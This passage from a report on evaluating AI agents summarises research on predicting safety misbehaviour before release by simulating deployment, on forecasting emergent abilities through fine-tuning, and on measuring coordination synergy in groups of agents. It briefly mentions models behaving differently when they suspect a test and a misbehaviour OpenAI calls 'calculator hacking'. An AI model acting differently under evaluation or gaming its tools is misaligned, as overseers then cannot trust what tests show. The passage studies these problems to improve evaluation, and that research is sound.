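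A model may act differently when it can tell that someone is testing it, and a puzzle with a hidden helper looks like a test. To reduce this problem, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI took users' conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user's message, and had a new model write the next reply (*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, 2026). The new model showed signs of suspecting a test about as rarely as in real use, and much less often than in ordinary evaluations.

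The method also predicted fairly well whether 20 kinds of misbehaviour would become more or less common after release. Where the true rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, it got the direction right 84 per cent of the time. Its worst error for GPT-5.4 was for what OpenAI calls "calculator hacking". It predicted this would occur in 1.7 of every 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of that error to differences between the simulated tools and the real ones.

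Delegation would be harder to predict this way. The main experiments replayed single replies from ChatGPT and excluded Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. An agent may decide to delegate only after hundreds of actions, and to replay such a run, the evaluator has to simulate the files, programs and other agents the model would have encountered. Williams and colleagues report promising early results with simulated tools for agents inside OpenAI, so the obstacle may be practical rather than fundamental.

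Another difficulty, which OpenAI acknowledges, is that outside researchers generally can't use real conversations because they are private. When Williams and colleagues replaced them with WildChat conversations, the predictions got worse but remained informative. Studying delegation, however, would require records of agents at work, and a collection of chats is a poor substitute for those.

### Predicting an ability before it appears

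All these methods estimate how often an existing model does something. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) try to predict when a future model will acquire an ability that current models lack. They found that fine-tuning on a task made the ability appear in weaker models than it otherwise would, and that more fine-tuning data made it appear in weaker models still. They used the size of this shift to estimate how capable a model would have to be to show the ability without fine-tuning.

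They describe a model's strength by its pretraining loss $L$. Performance stays at a floor $B$ until the loss drops below a threshold $E$, then rises in a straight line:

$$\text{performance} = A \cdot \max(E - L,\ 0) + B$$

The threshold depends on the number of fine-tuning examples $D$:

$$E(D) = k\,(\log D)^{\alpha} + C$$

Snell and colleagues fit $A$, $B$, $k$, $\alpha$ and $C$ to the results of many fine-tuning runs, then set $D$ to the small number of examples in an ordinary prompt. This gives the loss at which a model should begin to succeed from the prompt alone.

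They tested this with OpenLLaMA, a family of open models, using checkpoints with 3 billion parameters to predict when versions with 7 and 13 billion would succeed. On all four tests, the prediction was within 0.1 nats (the unit of pretraining loss) of the true threshold. For GSM8K and MMLU, a test of general knowledge, they could make successful predictions from models trained with about a quarter of the necessary computation, but the other two tests required about half. They also predicted that Llama 2 would begin to solve a difficult set of programming problems at around 325 billion parameters, but no Llama 2 model is large enough to check this.

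To apply the method to delegation, researchers would fine-tune small models on varying numbers of good delegation records and estimate when a larger model could delegate well without any. Snell and colleagues warn that fine-tuning may work less well for agents that have to combine many skills, and delegation needs several. The method would also predict only when a model could delegate, not when it would start. Tongyi DeepResearch, for example, had never called a sub-agent before fine-tuning but became good at delegating after it.

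Later work has forecast abilities in other ways. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) discusses Snell and colleagues' method alongside PassUntil, which samples from a small model until it succeeds and so measures success rates too low for ordinary tests. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) reports predictions for individual training runs. In 30 small models of identical design, the researchers watched for a component that models need before they can continue a repeated pattern. Models that formed this component earlier also tended to gain the ability earlier, with a rank correlation of 0.977, and the warning typically came about 15 per cent of the training run in advance. To use this method for delegation, researchers would first have to find a similar precursor.

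### Is the group more than its members?

Testing agents one at a time can't show what they would do together, so it would have missed most of what happened on OpenAI's message board. To detect such behaviour, evaluators have to run whole groups and need a way to tell whether the agents are coordinating or just working in parallel.

Riedl's measure, introduced earlier with the three senses of "emergent", was designed for this. It starts from the different ways in which two agents can carry information about an outcome. Suppose each of two agents picks 0 or 1 at random. If the outcome simply copies the first agent's choice, all the information is unique to that agent. If the two always choose alike and the outcome copies them, the information is redundant, since either one is enough. But if the outcome is 1 only when their choices differ, neither choice alone gives any information about it,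 while the two together determine it completely. That joint information is called synergy. For any two agents $X_1$ and $X_2$ and an outcome $Y$,

$$I(X_1,X_2;Y) = \text{Red} + \text{Un}_1 + \text{Un}_2 + \text{Syn}$$

where the terms on the right are the redundant information, the information unique to each agent and the synergy.

Riedl's guessing game rewards synergy because identical agents get stuck in it. In Riedl's example, ten agents' guesses have to add up to 55. If all of them guess 5, the total is 50 and the feedback is "too low". If all then guess 6, the total is 60 and the feedback is "too high", so they keep alternating between the two. The group succeeds if half guess 5 and half guess 6, but the agents can't talk or see one another's guesses, and they aren't told how many others there are.

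He ran 600 games with groups of ten GPT-4.1 agents, 200 under each of three prompts. One prompt gave only the rules, another added a persona, and the third added both a persona and an instruction to think about the other agents. One test used the score $S$ defined earlier. Another measured the synergy between two agents in predicting what the pair would do next. To see how large the scores would be without real coordination, he shuffled the data to break up the agents' identities or the timing between them.

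Both tests found synergy under all three prompts, but only when Riedl pooled many games. On the first test, about 3.5 per cent of individual games were significant at the usual 5 per cent level, fewer than the roughly 5 per cent expected by chance. An evaluator therefore couldn't use this test to decide whether a particular group was coordinated in a single incident, such as the one in July.

The prompts changed how the agents coordinated, but success rates did not differ significantly between prompts. The guesses of three agents together reliably predicted the group's next error only when the prompt told agents to think about the others. Even then, three agents predicted it no better than the best pair among them, so the coordination was mostly shared alignment, not an elaborate division of roles. Neither synergy nor redundancy predicted success on its own, but each strengthened the other's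 effect by 27 per cent on the log-odds scale. This fits the idea that a team needs both a common aim and different contributions, though the evidence comes from one game.

Riedl repeated the experiment with other models. Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters and Gemini 2.0 Flash gave similar results. The 8-billion-parameter Llama mostly failed to stop going back and forth, and some Qwen3 agents got stuck reasoning about what the others might be thinking.

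Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, argue that researchers should call a system's behaviour emergent only if it carries synergistic information about outcomes that matter for the task. This criterion doesn't depend on how researchers score performance, unlike claims about abilities that appear abruptly with scale. Riedl and Rosas accept that it does depend on other choices, including what counts as a part, which outcome to predict, how far ahead to look and how to define redundancy. A full calculation is also impractical for six or more agents because the number of terms grows so fast, so researchers mostly analyse only pairs.

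Synergy is also different from delegation. The agents in the guessing game had some synergy but never gave each other tasks. An orchestrator could delegate the same job to ten agents and get ten identical answers, which would be highly redundant. To detect delegation in a group, an evaluator has to record who sent each request, who accepted it, what came back and whether the sender used it.

The four conditions also apply to groups, with small changes. The evaluator can tell agents to divide the work, offer them a forum, leave a shared folder that nobody mentions, or isolate them, with the same total budget each time. Each group counts as one observation, however many agents it contains, because the agents influence one another. If 30 groups with an unmentioned folder never divide their work, the true rate at which such groups do so could still be nearly 10 per cent. Testing 30 groups as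 large as the July message board would take 36,000 agents.
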